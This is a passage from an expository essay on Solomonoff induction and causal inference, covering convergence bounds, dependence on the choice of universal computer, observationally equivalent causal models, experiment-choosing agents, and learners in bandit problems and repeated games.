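The second form of the predictor needs a measure of how complicated a hypothesis is. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and halts. A string of a million ones has a very short program, but the shortest program for a million random coin tosses is usually about as long as the list of tosses. The complexity $K(\nu)$ of a hypothesis $\nu$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. A fair coin takes very few bits, and a coin whose bias has fifty arbitrary binary digits takes roughly fifty more.

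The universal mixture uses these lengths as prior weights:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)} \, \nu(x).$$

A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The predictor's weighted sum includes every computable distribution, along with some semimeasures that a program can only approximate from below. The mathematician Leonid Levin added these semimeasures because no algorithm can list all the computable distributions and nothing else.

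The toy machine shows why the two forms agree. Together, the copying programs give every string of $n$ bits the probability $2^{-n}$, as a fair coin does. So the toy predictor is also a mixture, with weight 1/2 on a fair coin, 1/4 on endless zeros and 1/4 on endless ones.

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) does the same for universal machines. Every program for such a machine consists of a code that names some other machine, followed by input for that machine. Each named machine defines a distribution over outputs when it is fed random input. Grouping the programs by their codes turns $M$ into a mixture of these distributions, each weighted by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its code. The two forms are exactly equal with these weights, and they agree up to a constant factor with the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

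### A budget for forecast errors

Suppose the true distribution $\mu$ is computable. Solomonoff's bound of 1978, in the form that Hutter gives for any finite alphabet, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \big(M(a \mid x_{1:t-1}) - \mu(a \mid x_{1:t-1})\big)^2\right] \leq K(\mu)\ln 2 + C,$$

where the expectation is over sequences drawn from $\mu$ and the constant $C$ depends on the choice of computer.

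The proof is simplest for the mixture $\xi$, which gives any data at least $w_\mu$ times their true probability. The logarithm of $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ is therefore at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, and so is its average, the total relative entropy:

$$D_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \leq \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} = K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The probability of a stretch of data is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, and the total splits into one part for each time step:

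$$D_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[d_t], \qquad d_t = \sum_a \mu(a \mid x_{1:t-1})\ln\frac{\mu(a \mid x_{1:t-1})}{\xi(a \mid x_{1:t-1})}.$$

The last step uses the fact that the squared errors at time $t$, added over all symbols, never exceed $d_t$. For example, if the true chance of heads is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.65, the squared errors add up to 0.045 and the relative entropy is about 0.047. Summing over all time steps gives the bound. An infinite sum of squared errors can be finite only if the errors tend to zero, so the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with $\mu$-probability 1.

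If binary data come from a distribution with $K(\mu) = 100$ bits, the bound on the expected total squared error is $100 \ln 2 \approx 69.3$, ignoring the constant. A forecast that is off by 0.1 or more for one symbol is off by the same amount for the other, so it adds at least 0.02 to the total. The expected number of such forecasts is therefore at most about 3,466, however long the sequence runs. For errors of 0.01 or more, the limit is a hundred times higher.

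Hutter reports a sharper result in his 2007 paper that mostly rules out the possibility that the average hides rare sequences with far more errors. In the same example, it implies that, with probability above 99.99%, at most 8,930 forecasts are ever off by 0.1 or more.

Solomonoff's bound limits the number of errors, which the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not, but it doesn't determine when they will happen. A sequence that consists of zeros up to position $10^{100}$ and ones from then on has a short program, yet the learner will probably give the first 1 a very low probability. The bound also assumes that the learner's actions don't change what it sees.

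The proof also shows how forecast errors are related to belief in the truth. As in the Blackwell–Dubins proof, $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ is the truth's posterior weight divided by its prior weight, so

$$D_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{w_\mu(x_{1:n})}{w_\mu}\right].$$

The learner's accumulated forecast error, measured in relative entropy, equals the average growth in the logarithm of the truth's weight. For the truth's weight to rise from $2^{-100}$ to nearly 1, the learner must accumulate almost 69.3 nats of error, the most the bound allows. If the other hypotheses' combined forecasts are already correct, the learner makes no errors and the truth's weight stays at $2^{-100}$. The bound holds in both cases because it is only an upper limit on the error.

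### What the bound takes for granted

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, notes that the same proof works for any countable list of hypotheses and any positive weights, as long as the true distribution $\mu$ is on the list. Solomonoff's predictor is distinctive in how much its list covers. Hutter considers the assumption that $\mu$ is computable a mild one, since the list covers all of today's valid theories of physics. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, finds the assumption hard to evaluate, and recalls the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature, as far as he knew, did not share statisticians' computational limits.

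The choice of computer also matters. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a fixed translation program, so complexities on two computers differ by at most a constant. But this constant can be arbitrarily large. If the distribution in the example takes 1,000 bits on a different computer, the limit on the number of errors of 0.1 or more rises from 3,466 to about 34,657. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes a "gruesome" machine, on which ten zeros followed by endless ones is a simpler sequence than endless zeros. A predictor that uses this machine may well predict a 1 after ten zeros.

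Convergence with probability 1 also allows exceptions. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for $\mu$ if it passes every algorithmic test of whether it is typical of $\mu$. Lattimore and Hutter prove in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that no universal mixture's forecasts converge on all such sequences. The exceptional sequences have probability zero, and this limitation matters much less in practice than the choice of computer.

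### Why no hypothesis has to win

Hutter writes in his 2011 article that the posterior may fail to concentrate on the true hypothesis if some rivals are asymptotically indistinguishable from it. He adds that the forecasts are still good and that the bound does not require the hypotheses to be identifiable.

Levin's extension of the list makes the mixture $\xi$ a hypothesis in its own mixture, so the truth always has this rival. The posterior weight of $\xi$ is its prior weight times $\xi(x)/\xi(x) = 1$, so no data can change it. The weight of the truth therefore never reaches 1. The weight lost to $\xi$ is tiny if the program for $\xi$ is long, but other rivals can take far more.

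In the example of the posterior stuck at 1/11, the rival differed from the truth only in the first symbol. Weighting by length can give such a rival much more prior weight than the truth. Suppose the true process is a fair coin except that the first toss lands heads with probability 0.9, and the exception adds ten bits to the program. The plain fair coin then starts with 1,024 times as much weight as the truth, and the odds in its favor remain at least about 569 to 1 forever.

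The sealed box from the beginning has two kinds of program. A one-coin program copies one random bit for every bit it prints. A two-coin program reads two random bits and prints 1 if they match. For any $n$ printed bits, exactly one sequence of random bits makes the one-coin program print them, and it has weight $2^{-n}$. For the two-coin program, $2^n$ sequences work, each with weight $2^{-2n}$, for the same total of $2^{-n}$. The two programs' weights therefore differ only because of the lengths of their fixed instructions. If the two-coin instructions are ten bits longer, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of one coin. For the glued coin, a learner that considers only these two programs gives a 1 a probability of about 0.9995, even if the box holds two coins and the correct probability is 0.5.

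Fair coin tosses are a more extreme case. Any finite program, run with no further input, either prints an infinite sequence or eventually stops printing. There are only countably many finite programs, and a fair coin produces any given infinite sequence with probability zero. So with probability 1, no finite program reproduces the whole sequence of tosses, because each one eventually prints a wrong symbol or stops printing.

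When the data are tosses of a fair coin, the forecast tends to 1/2, because the fair coin is a computable distribution and the convergence bound therefore applies to it. As the tosses continue, longer programs replace those that fail to match them. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that any program shorter than 990 bits reproduces the results is less than 1 in 1,000, since there are fewer than $2^{990}$ such programs and $2^{1000}$ possible results. The surviving programs are therefore nearly always about as long as the data or longer. Roughly half their weight is on programs that print a 0 next and half on those that print a 1. A contributor to the online discussion *Solomonoff induction on a random string* concludes that the predictor will keep searching for a pattern forever, and considers this acceptable in a theory that allows infinite resources.

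### Do beliefs about the program settle down?

Even if no single program has to end up with nearly all of the probability, do the learner's beliefs about the program tape still converge? For example, does its probability that the seventh bit on the tape is a 1 approach a limit?

The learner treats the tape as a series of fair coin tosses, and the tape determines the output. By Lévy's convergence theorem, the learner's probability for a statement about the tape therefore converges with probability 1 under any $\mu$ that has positive weight in the mixture, which includes every computable distribution. The limit need not be 0 or 1, because the output may never reveal the bits that the statement is about.

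This argument does not cover arbitrary sequences, such as one that an adversary constructs to upset the learner. On such sequences, the learner's beliefs about hypotheses may never settle. Sterkenburg notes that for any two predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. A universal computer could use its first program bit to choose which of the two to run. If the forecasts keep differing about the symbols that occur, the odds on that bit keep changing, so the learner's belief about it never settles.

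### Sequences without randomness

Solomonoff's learner comes closer to finding the truth when the data contain no randomness. Suppose a 100-bit program prints an infinite binary sequence. Any program that prints a wrong digit is permanently removed from the sum, so wrong continuations lose weight over time. The weight of the data never falls below $2^{-100}$, because the 100-bit program always remains in the sum.

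This limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the learner always guesses the digit with the higher forecast. If the guess is wrong, the correct digit had a forecast of at most 1/2, so the value of $M$ on the data falls by at least half, which can happen at most 100 times.

Hutter shows that the learner's probability for the correct continuation also tends to 1, even for stretches of unlimited length. This happens because, as the data grow, $M(x_{1:n})$ falls towards the total weight of the programs that print this exact sequence forever, so the weight of all other programs that still fit the data tends to 0.

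If the hypotheses form a numbered list, a simpler method can find the true sequence. The learner predicts with the first hypothesis on the list that the data have not refuted, and moves to the next unrefuted one after each error. If the true sequence is number $m$, the learner reaches it after at most $m - 1$ errors and then keeps it. Hutter notes that this can still take arbitrarily long. For example, if hypothesis $i$ predicts $i$ ones followed by endless zeros, a learner that has seen only ones cannot tell how far down the list the true hypothesis is.

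Even complete certainty about the sequence does not determine which program produced it. Two programs can compute the binary digits of $\pi$ from different formulas, with different intermediate values. If one is 100 bits long and the other 103, the odds favor the shorter program by 8 to 1 at the start and are unchanged after a trillion digits. The two would respond differently if someone tampered with an intermediate value, but the digits of $\pi$ contain no evidence about which response would occur. A learner that keeps only the shortest description would choose the 100-bit program, even though the data support both equally.

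### One predictor, several sets of beliefs

The learner's forecasts alone do not determine what its hypotheses are. After the data 00001, the toy predictor forecasts 1/2 for every later symbol. If we describe the predictor as a mixture of three distributions, it now assigns probability 1 to the fair coin. If we describe it as a collection of finite programs, the final 1 has ruled out the program that prints endless zeros, and the copying program that produced the data will print nothing more. Both descriptions give the same value of $M$ for every string.

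The same freedom exists for universal computers. Wood and colleagues proved that weighing programs and using universal mixtures give exactly the same class of predictors. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) extends this result by showing that the class stays the same if the random program bits come from any computable distribution that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability, instead of from a fair coin.

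For example, each program bit could be a one with probability 0.8. A program's weight would then depend on how many ones it contains as well as on its length. But any predictor built this way is identical to one that weighs the programs of some other universal computer by length alone. Sterkenburg calls the combined result a representation theorem and concludes that the preference for short programs comes partly from how the predictor is described. In his 2016 paper, he interprets the equivalence to mean that choosing a universal computer amounts to choosing a prior.

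Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, goes further. To model learning from a collection of separate sequences, Young uses a predictor that averages over other universal predictors, and proves that this yields nothing outside Solomonoff's original class. In the proof, Young rewrites an arbitrary universal mixture $\xi$ as

$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi' + \delta c,$$

where $\xi'$ is another universal mixture, $c$ is a mixture over the new list of hypotheses and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. In the original description, the learner spreads its belief over all the computable distributions. In the new one, it is almost certain of the single hypothesis $\xi'$ before it has seen anything. The two learners agree on every forecast, so no test of their forecasts could tell which description is right.

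Solomonoff's predictor therefore has no definite degree of belief in a hypothesis until someone chooses a list of hypotheses and their weights. A program that stores such a list and updates its weights has a definite posterior, which people can inspect. But the convergence theorem gives no reason to prefer one list over another that yields the same forecasts.

Solomonoff might not have minded that the guarantee covers only predictions. He wrote in 1997 that he liked how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method went from data to probabilities "without explicitly considering various theories". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* acknowledges that people find models satisfying because they like to understand what is happening, but argues that only the predictions matter from a purely utilitarian point of view. That view is reasonable only if no decision depends on a what-if question.

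### What computable versions can lose

No program can compute $M$ exactly, so anyone who wants to use it must approximate it, for instance by running only short programs for a limited time. Defenders of the theory offer such approximations when critics object that nobody can compute $M$. Neth argues that this undermines their usual reply to another objection, that the predictor depends on an arbitrary choice of computer. They reply that all the versions converge with enough data, but the approximations need not converge with one another.

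The argument relies on a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. This sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never does better on it than random guessing, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. Every computable predictor therefore fails on at least one computable sequence, while Solomonoff's predictor succeeds on all of them.

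Two approximations to Solomonoff's predictor can fail on different sequences. Suppose one predictor always gives the next bit probability 1/2 of being zero, while another always gives it probability 1. The first assigns probability 0 to an infinite sequence of zeros, and the second assigns it probability 1. Even after a million zeros, their forecasts for the next bit are still 1/2 and 1. Even the first predictor counts as an approximation because, as Sterkenburg points out, any computable predictor does for a suitable choice of universal computer and time limit.

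If one approximation is not absolutely continuous with respect to another, it gives positive probability to some event that the other gives probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart's result implies that the first must then also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement. Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to agree about which events have probability zero. They would then converge, but only by ruling out some computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff's predictor was meant to avoid.

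An approximation to Solomonoff's predictor that is a mixture over a shorter list of distributions keeps part of the original guarantee. The error bound still holds for every distribution on that list, with the weights the designer has chosen. Sterkenburg therefore advises designers to think hard about which assumptions their learning method relies on, instead of treating the method as a step towards a universal one.

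## Two causal models that fit the same data

In the sealed box example, the learner never saw the coins. But even a learner that fully observes two variables may be unable to answer a what-if question about them, because the same data often fit several accounts of which one causes the other. Experiments can settle many of these questions, but not all.

### Equations and interventions

Researchers often describe a mechanism with a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as a set of random background variables plus one equation for each remaining variable. Each equation computes its variable from background variables and other variables in the model.

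An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, writes $do(X=1)$ for the intervention that sets $X$ to 1. A counterfactual is a question about a case that has already happened, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. To answer it, we update the probabilities of the background variables using what happened, then replace the equation for the drug and recompute the outcome.

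Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which a drug's observed association with survival is the opposite of its average effect. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients develop, so 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The model also implies the counterfactual that about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken the drug, so the doctors were right to withhold it from them.

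These answers are easy to compute because the equations are known. A learner that sees only data also has to work out the equations.

### Which variable is the cause?

Let $X$ be a fair coin and let $Y$ equal $X$ nine times in ten. Two hypotheses could explain this:

$$\text{“}X\text{ causes }Y\text{”:}\quad X = U,\;\; Y = X \oplus N \qquad\qquad \text{“}Y\text{ causes }X\text{”:}\quad Y = U,\;\; X = Y \oplus N$$

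Here $U$ is a fair coin, $N$ is 1 with probability 0.1, and $\oplus$ means the value flips when $N$ is 1. Under both hypotheses, the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 0.45, and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 0.05, so the hypotheses are observationally equivalent.

Now suppose that someone sets $X$ to 1. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.9. If $Y$ causes $X$, the intervention overwrites the only equation that links them, and $Y$ remains a fair coin. (In the same way, moving the needle of a barometer by hand does not change the weather.)

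| | Chance that $Y=1$ after seeing $X=1$ | Chance that $Y=1$ after setting $X$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ causes $Y$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $Y$ causes $X$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Learner with equal priors | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The likelihood ratio is 1 for every pair, so a learner with equal priors will answer 0.7 however many pairs it observes, even though the correct answer is either 0.9 or 0.5.

The answer also depends on which other hypotheses the designer includes. Suppose the designer adds a third, in which a hidden coin determines $X$, and $Y$ matches the coin nine times in ten. This gives the pairs the same distribution, but setting $X$ has no effect on $Y$. If the learner gives all three hypotheses equal weight, the answer is about 0.63 instead of 0.7, although the forecasts of the pairs are the same.

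Observing a third variable may not help either. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which $X$ influences $Z$ and $Z$ influences $Y$ with the reversed chain. If each link flips the value one time in ten, each combination of values for the three variables has the same probability in both chains. But if $X$ is set to 1, $Y$ equals 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the reversed one.

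### What a randomised trial leaves open

An experimenter who could set $X$ would soon learn the direction of influence, but even a perfect experiment can leave counterfactual questions unanswered.

Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide who gets a treatment, and half of each group recovers. Perhaps the treatment does nothing. Or perhaps it helps half the patients and harms the other half. These hypotheses differ in how common four kinds of patient are:

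| Kind of patient | Share if the treatment does nothing | Share if it helps half and harms half |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 1/2 | 0 |
| Recovers only if treated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Never recovers | 1/2 | 0 |

The trial shows how each patient fares under only one condition. Both hypotheses predict that half of each group will recover, so even a trial with a billion patients could not distinguish them. But a treated patient who recovered would certainly have recovered untreated if the treatment does nothing, and would certainly not have if it helps half of patients and harms the other half. A learner with equal priors on the two hypotheses will always assign a probability of 0.5 to this patient having recovered untreated.

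Bareinboim and colleagues discuss the reverse case, a treated patient who died, and note that the answer can determine who or what is to blame.

Trials often provide some information about counterfactuals. If 80% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients recover, then between 10% and 30% of all patients must be people who would recover with or without treatment. For a treated patient who recovered, the probability of having recovered untreated is therefore between 0.125 and 0.375. A larger trial would measure these two limits more precisely but would not bring them closer together.

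Recording more about each patient might distinguish the two models. If a genetic marker separated the patients the treatment helps from those it harms, the researchers could compare recovery rates within each group and see the difference. They could also treat the same patients at one time and not at another, but they would have to assume that a patient responds the same way each time. Without such additional data, they would need assumptions about the models' equations. The short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* makes the general point that computing counterfactuals requires a structural model or at least some properties of one.

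### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl sorts questions into three layers. The first, association, covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another. The second, intervention, covers the effects of actions. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the answers in one layer almost never determine all the answers in the next.

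They say the intervention layer collapses into the association layer for a given model if every other model with the same observational probabilities also has the same interventional probabilities. Somebody who knew all the observational probabilities could then work out the effect of every action. Likewise, the counterfactual layer collapses if the results of all possible experiments determine every counterfactual.

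The causal hierarchy theorem covers models with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values. The counterfactual probabilities of such a model form a finite list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a high-dimensional cube. Models with identical lists count as one. According to the theorem, the points at which any collapse occurs have a total volume of zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse. This is the sense in which the layers "almost always" remain distinct.

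For the step from observation to intervention, the result is even stronger, because Bareinboim and colleagues find no exceptions at all. If the variables in a model are correlated, one can build another model in which a hidden common cause produces the same correlations and no observed variable affects any other. If the variables are independent, one can add an effect that doesn't show up in the data. For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient:

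- people who take the treatment and recover, and would have recovered anyway;
- people who take it and don't recover, and wouldn't have recovered without it;
- people who don't take it and recover, and would also have recovered with it;
- people who don't take it and don't recover, but would have recovered with it.

Giving the treatment to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, even though half of those who take it recover and so do half of those who don't.

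Experimental results can sometimes determine counterfactuals. If $Y$ always equals $X$, with no noise, we can learn from experiments on $X$ what $Y$ would have been in every individual case. A small amount of randomness usually removes this certainty.

A layer fails to collapse if even one question in it remains open, so the theorem does not imply that most what-if questions are unanswerable. Exceptions with zero volume can also still be common in practice. Engineers, for example, design switches and logic gates to be as nearly deterministic as possible rather than drawing them at random from a smooth distribution.

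In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar conclusion without using volume. They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of models, the topological counterpart of a negligible set. Specialists do not dispute the need for assumptions. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe the field as requiring assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading their theorem as proof that causal inference is impossible, since much of the field studies which assumptions make it possible.

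### Writing interventions into the model

Pearl has argued that statistics needs extra notation, such as the $do$-operator, to answer causal questions. The statistician Andrew Gelman has complained that such notation makes statistical problems needlessly complicated. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, argue that ordinary probability is enough, as long as the model covers every setting one wants to ask about, including hypothetical ones.

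Mlodozeniec and colleagues' main example is a survey of how severe people's headaches are, how much aspirin they take and how long the headaches last. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, so higher doses can be associated with longer headaches even if aspirin shortens them. To predict the effect of assigning a dose, they add a second copy of the three variables. In this copy, the dose no longer depends on severity, but severity and dose affect duration exactly as they do in the survey. They can use the survey to estimate the shared parameters and compute the effect with the ordinary rules of probability.

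The same method works for $X$ and $Y$. Each hypothesis includes a probability for the value that $Y$ would take if someone set $X$ to 1, and averaging these probabilities gives 0.7 without any special notation. The hypotheses therefore cover interventions, which distributions over the observed sequence alone do not. Mlodozeniec and colleagues seem to be right that causal questions fit into ordinary Bayesian modelling.

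Their argument leaves the answer just as dependent on the prior, and they don't claim otherwise. They note that several causal graphs can imply the same conditional independencies, and that no test on the observed data can choose between such graphs, even with infinite data. The graph in the aspirin example implies no independencies, so severity, dose and duration can go in any of six causal orders and still fit every possible survey. A Bayesian can always compute a posterior over the effect of a dose, but some uncertainty will generally remain unless the prior rules out enough alternatives.

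Counterfactuals require further choices. Suppose that headaches of a certain severity typically last two hours divided by the number of tablets taken, multiplied by a random factor. A friend with such a headache takes two tablets, and it lasts 1.5 hours instead of the typical one hour, so the factor is 1.5. If she had taken half a tablet, the typical duration would have been four hours, and applying the same factor gives six. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that one can also write an equation that replaces the factor with its inverse for doses below one tablet, which gives 2 hours and 40 minutes. Both equations fit any survey equally well, because the factor and its inverse have the same distribution.

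Whether the factor should carry over depends on what it represents. It should if it reflects the friend's body weight, but probably not if it reflects how much aspirin was in those particular tablets. The modeller cannot distinguish these cases from data on doses and durations alone, and so has to decide which one to assume.

### Simplicity and noise as tie-breakers

A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't settle the direction when $X$ is a fair coin, because the two descriptions are mirror images and equally long. It might when $X$ is biased. Suppose $X$ is 1 with probability 0.3 and $Y$ still equals $X$ nine times in ten. The hypothesis that $X$ causes $Y$ needs only the numbers 0.3 and 0.1. To produce the same data, the hypothesis that $Y$ causes $X$ needs three less convenient numbers: $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.34, and $X$ differs from $Y$ with probability 7/34 when $Y$ is 1 and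 1/22 when $Y$ is 0.

If the description in which $Y$ causes $X$ is 12 bits longer, a prior like Solomonoff's favours "$X$ causes $Y$" by 4,096 to 1. These odds come entirely from the prior and never change, as with the one-coin and two-coin programs for the sealed box. If $Y$ in fact causes $X$, the learner will keep putting the probability that $Y$ is 1 after someone sets $X$ to 1 at almost exactly 0.9, although the correct probability is 0.34.

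Another approach is to make assumptions about the noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues mention additive noise models, in which an effect equals some function of its cause plus noise that is usually assumed to be independent of the cause. Flipping a bit is the binary version of adding noise. In the example with probability 0.3, flips are equally common for both values of $X$, so the noise is independent of $X$. If $Y$ were the cause, the flips would have to be more than four times as common when $Y$ is 1 as when $Y$ is 0.

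A learner that considers only hypotheses with independent noise can therefore discover the direction from the data, but only because it has already excluded the hypothesis that would have fit equally well. Against the best remaining hypothesis in which $Y$ causes $X$, each pair adds about 0.03 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds in favor of $X$ causing $Y$, which gives odds of around $10^{13}$ to 1 after 1,000 pairs.

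That hypothesis can be plausible. Let $Y$ be a disease that 34% of patients have, and let $X$ be a test that misses about 21% of cases and gives a false alarm for about 4.5% of healthy patients. Tests often have different rates for the two kinds of error. A learner that assumes independent noise would become ever more certain that a positive test result causes the disease. The three rates would have to match in a very particular way to mislead the learner, and such coincidences are arguably rare. This is a reasonable defence of the assumption, but it concerns which mechanisms are plausible before seeing the data, so it belongs to the prior.

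With three or more variables, researchers often assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the structure of the causal graph makes them so, not because of a numerical coincidence. Bareinboim and colleagues note that such assumptions often let researchers recover parts of the causal graph from observations. For instance, if a burglary and an earthquake can each set off an alarm, the two may be independent overall but correlated when the alarm rings. A chain from burglary to alarm to earthquake would not normally produce this pattern. But faithfulness also rules out the treatment that looks useless and would raise recovery to 75%, and it does so without any evidence about that treatment.

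### Choosing experiments that separate mechanisms

Experiments produce data for which the hypotheses make different predictions, so the learner doesn't need a tie-breaker of this kind. In the original example, where $X$ is a fair coin, suppose someone repeatedly sets $X$ to 1. Each time $Y$ comes out as 1, the odds for "$X$ causes $Y$" go up by a factor of 1.8, and each time it comes out as 0, they go down by a factor of five. Nine 1s in ten attempts turn even odds into about 40 to 1 and move the learner's answer from 0.7, where a million passive observations would have left it, to 0.89.

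Randomising a treatment works for the same reason. As Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain, a coin toss replaces whatever normally determines who gets the treatment, so the difference between the groups reflects the treatment's effect. The intervention and its results are now part of the observed sequence, and the convergence theorems concern forecasts of that sequence.

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, automates the search for informative experiments. A large language model proposes candidate mechanisms as equations, and a separate numerical program fits them to the data and computes their posterior weights. The agent then looks for the experiment $a$ on which the candidates disagree most, as measured in the chemistry tests by

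$$V(a) = \sum_m p(m \mid D)\,\big(\mu_m(a) - \bar\mu(a)\big)^2,$$

where $\mu_m(a)$ is the result that candidate $m$ predicts, $\bar\mu(a)$ is the weighted average of these predictions and $D$ is the data so far. If none of the candidates fits well enough, the language model proposes more. For the two hypotheses about $X$ and $Y$ with equal weights, watching another pair scores 0, while setting $X$ to 1 and recording $Y$ scores 0.04. The agent would therefore choose to intervene.

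Murphy tested the agent on 57 simulated chemical reactions. The agent could control seven conditions, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances, and had to find a law for the reaction rate. It started with three measurements and chose 22 more. A run passed if the law accurately predicted the rate under new conditions. The agent passed 78.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for an earlier system, LLM-AutoSciLab, with the same number of measurements.

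The choice of experiments accounts for part of this success. On 12 of the reactions, Murphy compared chosen experiments with random ones. After 15 measurements, the squared prediction error with chosen experiments was 31% or 13% of the error with random ones, depending on the method for approximating the posterior. The language model's proposals also mattered. When the agent had only nine standard mechanisms to choose from, the pass rate after 15 measurements was 33 percentage points lower. By default the agent gives all candidates equal prior weight, although Murphy adds a penalty for complexity in some tests. So the data largely determine which candidate the agent favors, but only among those that the language model or the designer has supplied.

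An agent can pass the test without finding the true mechanism. For one reaction, the agent's law was the true law multiplied by three extra factors, one for acidity and one for each of two concentrations, and its predictions were still accurate enough to pass. Murphy scores predictions for new experiments rather than whether the agent recovers a unique mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict nearly the same results. This is a sensible standard for someone who wants to know what an action will do.

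Murphy also restricts the agent to interventions and leaves counterfactuals aside. Under one hypothesis the treatment does nothing, and under the other it helps half the patients and harms the other half. Both predict a recovery rate of one half no matter who receives the treatment, so $V(a)$ is zero for every way of assigning it and the agent would have no reason to prefer one trial to another.

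## Players and agents who learn only from the path they take

Murphy's agent chose its experiments to tell mechanisms apart. Most agents act for other reasons, such as profit or reward, and gather data only as a by-product. Such an agent learns what happens along the path it takes, but its forecasts for every other path can be wrong. Because its beliefs also determine its actions, a false belief can keep it from ever seeing the evidence against that belief.

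### Why an agent may never try the better option

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in every round, and each option pays either 1 or nothing. Option A pays half the time, and the agent knows this. Option B pays with probability 0.9 in world 1 and 0.1 in world 2. World 1 is the real one, but the agent gives it a prior weight of only 0.3. To the agent, B is therefore worth

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

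An agent that maximises its immediate payoff takes A. Because A pays equally often in both worlds, the result carries no information about which world is real, so the agent's belief in world 1 stays at 0.3 and it takes A again. Its forecasts are perfect in every round, but it earns an average of 0.4 less per round than it would by taking B.

An agent tends to correct mistakes in the other direction. If world 2 is real and the agent gives world 1 a weight of 0.7, B looks worth 0.66, so the agent tries it. It will probably get nothing, which cuts its belief in world 1 to about 0.21 and sends it back to A. But an agent that starts with the same weight when world 1 is real can also abandon B. It does so permanently as soon as B has failed more often than it has paid, which happens with probability 1/9.

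A more patient agent would test B. Trying B once lowers the expected payoff by 0.16. B pays with probability 0.34, and the agent then estimates its value at about 0.74. If the agent tries B once and stays with it only if it pays, it therefore gains an average of 0.08 in every later round. Any agent that values each round at more than two-thirds of the round before will find this worthwhile, though an unlucky start can still drive it back to A.

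### Repeated games and untested threats

When several agents learn at once, each one's data also depend on what the others do. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who play the same game together repeatedly. Each player knows their own payoffs and has beliefs about the others' strategies. A strategy specifies a move after every possible history. The beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. Absolute continuity then holds, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that every player comes to predict how the game will continue. If the players also maximise their expected payoffs, their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy.

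The theorem does not imply that players learn what their opponents would do after moves that nobody makes. Suppose two shops decide every week whether to keep their prices high or cut them. If both keep them high, each earns 3, and if both cut, each earns 1. If only one cuts, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each shop plans to keep its price high whatever happens. But each assigns a probability of only 0.3 to the other having this plan, and 0.7 to the other responding to a single cut by charging low prices forever.

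A shop that cuts its price expects 5 in the first week and an average of $0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 1 = 2.2$ in each later week, compared with 3 every week if it doesn't. If it values each week at more than about 71% of the week before, it will not cut its price. Both shops keep their prices high forever and predict each other's prices perfectly, but each still gives a probability of 0.7 to a price war that would never happen.

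Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion holds here, because the prices match those of a Nash equilibrium in which both shops really would retaliate. But the shops' actual strategies aren't a Nash equilibrium, since either shop could cut its price and earn 5 every week. Patience encouraged the agent to test option B, but it discourages the shops from testing each other, because they think a test might do permanent damage.

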